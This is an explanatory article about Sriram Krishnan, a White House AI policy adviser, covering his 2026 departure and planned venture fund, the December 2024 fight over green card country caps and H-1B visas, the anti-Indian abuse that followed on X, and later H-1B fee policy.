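The public learned much more about Krishnan's colleagues. Fortune (2025) listed boards that Kupor was leaving, including that of the location company Foursquare. Sacks and Craft Ventures sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of it Sacks's own, according to a government ethics memo that Fortune (2025) reported. But in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), a senator asked why the White House had given Sacks a waiver to advise on crypto while he still had investments in the industry. Critics could dispute specific figures in Sacks's case, but for Krishnan they had only two certificate numbers.

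### Departure and the new fund

On 6 June 2026, Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (South China Morning Post, 2026). He planned to start an outside institution to influence AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks said he would stay on as an outside adviser. Krishnan's last day was 30 June.

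By October he was raising about $500 million for a venture fund to invest in more mature AI companies, according to three people cited in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. 金融界's *特朗普前AI顾问斯里拉姆・克里希南拟募集5亿美元AI风投基金* (2026) adds that he would be the only general partner and would favour American companies in national security and cybersecurity, especially those that might work with the government. He hoped to begin investing before the end of the year, but by early December there was no news of a launch.

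## The dispute over green cards and H-1B visas

The fight over Krishnan's appointment began with a post he wrote on X on 14 November 2024, more than five weeks before Trump named him. Musk had invited people to send DOGE ideas about "wasteful" and "insanely dumb" government spending, according to *In which Vivek and Elon say the quiet part really loud*, a commentary from the conservative think tank American Compass. "Anything to remove country caps for green cards / unlock skilled immigration", Krishnan replied, "would be huge."

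It was an odd request to send to DOGE, because the country cap isn't a spending programme and Congress wrote it into immigration law, so an advisory group could only recommend changing it. The post was also vague. Removing country caps would change who gets green cards but not how many are issued, while "unlock skilled immigration" could mean more visas of almost any kind. Krishnan's allies later defended removing the caps, while his critics mostly attacked what they took the broader phrase to mean.

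Many took it to mean H-1B visas. American Kahani called Krishnan "vocal about expanding the H-1B visa program", and India Weekly used nearly the same words. But the newsletter Slow Boring pointed out that his post didn't mention the programme, and Axios found that he hadn't specifically commented on it. An X user also reported finding no verified statement from him in favour of removing H-1B limits, in a correction drafted on 24 December and preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2024).

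Axios may have slightly overstated its claim. The Federal's *What's the row over Trump's AI adviser Sriram Krishnan's immigration views?* describes a December post, which India Weekly also mentions, in which Krishnan listed policies to encourage entrepreneurship. He wanted a visa for startup founders, and he wanted H-1B holders to be able to start companies or switch to that visa. If these reports are right, he had commented on what H-1B holders should be allowed to do, but not on how many there should be.

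### How the two systems fit together

An H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign professional for a few years. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees from American universities, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Universities and some research organisations can hire outside these limits. The visas have no per-country cap, and Indians receive most of them.

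A green card gives its holder permanent residence, with the freedom to change jobs and eventually apply for citizenship. About 140,000 employment-based green cards are available each year, and more than half go to the workers' spouses and children.

H-1B holders can apply for green cards while working in the United States, as can people on the L-1 visa, which Krishnan had used. Employers sponsor roughly twice as many people as there are green cards, which creates a queue. About 870,000 people were waiting in September 2021, according to *U.S. Employment-Based Immigration Policy* (Kandel, Wilson and Donovan, 2022). Most of them already lived in the United States on temporary visas, so arguments about green cards easily turn into arguments about H-1Bs.

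### The per-country ceiling

The ceiling decides who waits longest. The most useful account of it is the Congressional Research Service's *The Employment-Based Immigration Backlog*, which the service prepared for members of Congress in 2020. The law divides most employment-based green cards into three categories of 40,040 each, and people born in any one country may normally receive 7% of a category:

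40,040 × 0.07 ≈ 2,803

India and Iceland therefore have the same maximum. Iceland has too few applicants to come near it, while India has far more than 2,803 qualified applicants in every category.

If there are more green cards than applicants in a quarter, the ceiling doesn't apply to the remainder. In the 2019 fiscal year, Indians received 9,008 green cards in the first category, more than three times the nominal maximum, and 5,083 in the third. They received just 2,908 in the second category, for people with advanced degrees, because it had by far the longest queue and so almost no green cards were left over.

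A bill then before the Senate proposed phasing out the ceiling over three years without adding any green cards. The Congressional Research Service projected that, under the bill, people would receive green cards in the order they applied, wherever they were born. Indians and, to a lesser extent, Chinese applicants would wait less time, while people from most other countries, who often waited under a year, would have to join the same long line.

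| Category | Queue in 2020 | Projected queue in 2030, with or without the ceiling | Projected wait in 2030 without the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: extraordinary ability, leading academics, multinational managers | 120,000 | 268,000 | 7 years |
| Second: advanced degrees | 627,000 | 1,471,000 | 37 years |
| Third: skilled workers, graduates and some unskilled workers | 168,000 | 456,000 | 11 years |
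| All three | 915,000 | 2.2 million | |

The ceiling affects only the order of the queue, so the total is the same either way. To shorten the queue, Congress would have to authorize more green cards or let employers sponsor fewer people.

The queue has kept growing since. Neufeld (2025) put it at over a million approved petitions in October 2025. One petition can cover a whole family, so the number of people waiting may be considerably higher, and may be closer to the projected path to 2.2 million by 2030 than the petition count suggests.

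Ending the ceiling had support in both parties. The House of Representatives had passed a version of the bill in 2019 by 365 votes to 65, and Mike Lee, a Republican, sponsored it in the Senate, but it never became law.

### The last days of December

On 23 December, the day after Trump announced the appointment, the far-right activist Laura Loomer shared Krishnan's post and called his selection "deeply disturbing". Loomer, who had supported Trump's campaign, argued that Krishnan's views contradicted its "America First" agenda. After her post spread, the argument moved from green cards to H-1B visas, according to New Lines Magazine. One X user thought expanding H-1Bs would do as much damage as the NAFTA trade agreement or China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Immigration wasn't part of Krishnan's new job, though Axios noted that it could overlap with AI policy because AI companies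 need skilled workers.

Sacks defended his future colleague, saying that Krishnan wanted to remove the per-country caps on green cards, not the overall cap, and was "definitely not a 'career leftist'". Sacks was right about the November post, but his account of the law was less accurate. He said that every country "gets allocated the same number of green cards", but the law only sets the same maximum for each country, and India regularly exceeds it.

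Sacks also said Indians waited 11 years for a green card. The Congressional Research Service expected many Indians to wait decades, and some to die before their turn came. Sacks's figure may describe people then reaching the front of the queue, in which case it was too low for new applicants.

He added that Krishnan wanted the system to be "entirely merit-based". Krishnan wrote that "we need the best, regardless of where they happen to be born", and complained that the cap depends on birthplace and ignores citizenship. Removing the cap would end the distinction by birthplace, but wouldn't put the best people first. Within each category, a mediocre engineer who applied in 2015 would still come before a brilliant one who applied in 2020.

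Musk called his opponents' economic reasoning a "fixed pie" fallacy, meaning that they treated the number of jobs as fixed when new companies keep creating more. He made the comment while sharing a post by the investor Joe Lonsdale, who called Krishnan "America First" and wanted to recruit the world's best people, but opposed "more low-end H1B immigrants".

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, objected to the attacks on Krishnan's origins. When a social media user asked whether anyone had voted for "this Indian to run America", Khanna replied by asking why the same people didn't criticise Musk for being born in South Africa or Nvidia's Jensen Huang for being born in Taiwan.

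The dispute grew much larger on 26 December, when Ramaswamy, Musk's partner at DOGE, tried to explain why technology companies hire so many foreign-born engineers and children of immigrants. He blamed American culture, which he said had "venerated mediocrity over excellence" and admired prom queens and athletes more than mathematics champions. Axios called the earlier backlash a "warmup" for the outrage that followed. The tech side had until then argued that America needed exceptional people from abroad, but Ramaswamy seemed to be saying that ordinary Americans weren't good enough, which was a far harder case to make to Trump's voters. American Compass accused the tech side of "outright disdain for American workers".

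Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, became the most prominent opponent. On his *War Room* programme, he called H-1B visas a scam that let Silicon Valley replace Americans with cheaper foreigners, and he wanted to abolish them. On 27 December, Musk told critics that he and many of the people who built his companies were in America because of the H-1B, and promised to "go to war" over it.

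Trump took Musk's side the next day. He told the New York Post that he had always liked the visas and had "many H-1B visas on my properties", and he called H-1B "a great program". But he had suspended the entry of new H-1B workers in 2020. He may also have had a different visa in mind. H-1B jobs normally require a degree, while his hotels and golf clubs had mostly hired foreign staff on H-2A visas, which cover farm work, and H-2B visas, which cover other seasonal jobs such as housekeeping and waiting tables.

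By 29 December Musk had softened his position, calling the H-1B programme "broken" and in need of "major reform". He proposed a much higher minimum salary and a yearly charge for each visa, so that hiring from abroad would cost more than hiring an American. This largely addressed the critics' complaint about cheap labour, but not Bannon's demand to end the programme.

### The case against H-1B visas

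The best argument against the programme concerns bargaining power. Employers must pay H-1B workers at least a "prevailing wage", but for entry-level jobs this has been only about the 17th percentile of local wages for comparable work, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). An employer can legally pay less than about five in six comparable workers earn. Some of that gap is to be expected because beginners earn less than experienced people, but the rule still leaves employers plenty of room to undercut local wages.

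The worker also depends on the employer for the visa and, usually, for the green card. The Congressional Research Service warned that people in the queue could face exploitative conditions because they couldn't change jobs without losing their place. Someone in that position can't easily demand a raise or refuse to work weekends. American colleagues may suffer too, if their employer can hire someone cheaper who is less likely to quit.

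Outsourcing firms, which supply technical staff to other companies and compete largely on cost, made the problem worse. Employers want more H-1B visas than the limits allow, and until 2026 the government allocated them by random lottery. A routine support job had the same chance as a job designing chips, so a firm could win many visas by entering many names. Kandel and colleagues note that opponents of higher immigration also doubt there is a general shortage of workers.

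Supporters reply that skilled immigrants create jobs as well as compete for them. Some found companies, and others have skills that let an employer take on a project and hire Americans for the rest of the work. This argument is persuasive for the engineers Musk and Lonsdale had in mind. It is much weaker for visas given to people who do the same job as their American colleagues for less money, and Lonsdale didn't try to defend those visas.

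Krishnan proposed ending the per-country ceiling on green cards. Supporters of this change in Congress said that the ceiling encouraged some employers to hire Indians, because an Indian worker would be stuck in the job for so many years. Ending the ceiling would free many of those workers sooner, but if the number of green cards stayed the same, workers from other countries would wait longer and depend on their employers for longer. Freeing all of them sooner would require more green cards or fewer temporary workers, and the two sides mainly disagree about which to choose. Krishnan's phrase "unlock skilled immigration" suggests that he would choose more green cards, but he didn't say so.

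### Racist abuse on X

These arguments apply to workers from any country, but much of the reaction on X targeted Indians. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Anti-Indian Hate on X* (2025) covers 128 anti-Indian posts from between 22 December and 3 January, which had 138.54 million views by the end of that period. Thirty-six of the posts had more than a million views each, and 12 of those 36 called Indians a demographic threat to white America. The center linked the surge in anti-Indian posts to both Krishnan's appointment and Ramaswamy's post.

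The posts came from 85 accounts, 64 of which had paid blue check marks. According to The American Bazaar, the center judged that every post broke X's rules on hateful conduct, but X had suspended just one of the accounts and 125 of the posts were still up on 3 January.

These figures show that the abuse reached a large audience, but not how common it was. The posts averaged more than a million views each, so they were hardly typical of what people write on X. Measuring how common the abuse was would require a random sample of posts about Krishnan or about Indians, including the many that almost nobody read. The view count also isn't a count of people, because one person can see several posts, or the same one repeatedly.

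Lokmat Times reported that a later study by another institute found about 24,000 anti-Indian posts on X in 2025, nearly three times as many as in 2024. The study attributed the surge to a few very active accounts rather than broad public engagement. Three accounts wrote 525 of the posts.

### H-1B policy since the dispute

In September 2025, nine months after praising H-1B visas, Trump sided with their critics and ordered a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers from abroad. The usual fee was $2,000 to $5,000, and he exempted renewals and foreign students already in the country, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). In February 2026 his administration replaced the random lottery with one that favours better-paid and more skilled applicants. In June a federal judge, Leo Sorokin, ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee. He found that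 it was a tax Congress had never authorised and that the administration had skipped the required rulemaking, according to IANS's *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee* (2026). In July an appeals court refused to suspend his order, according to Raymond's *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security then turned to the slower process of formal rulemaking, and in August it proposed a fee of $103,265, which it expected to raise about $8.8 billion a year, according to the news agency Xinhua (2026). On 18 September Trump extended his original order for another year, to 21 September 2027. In mid-October the government still couldn't collect the $100,000 fee, and the new fee was still a proposal.
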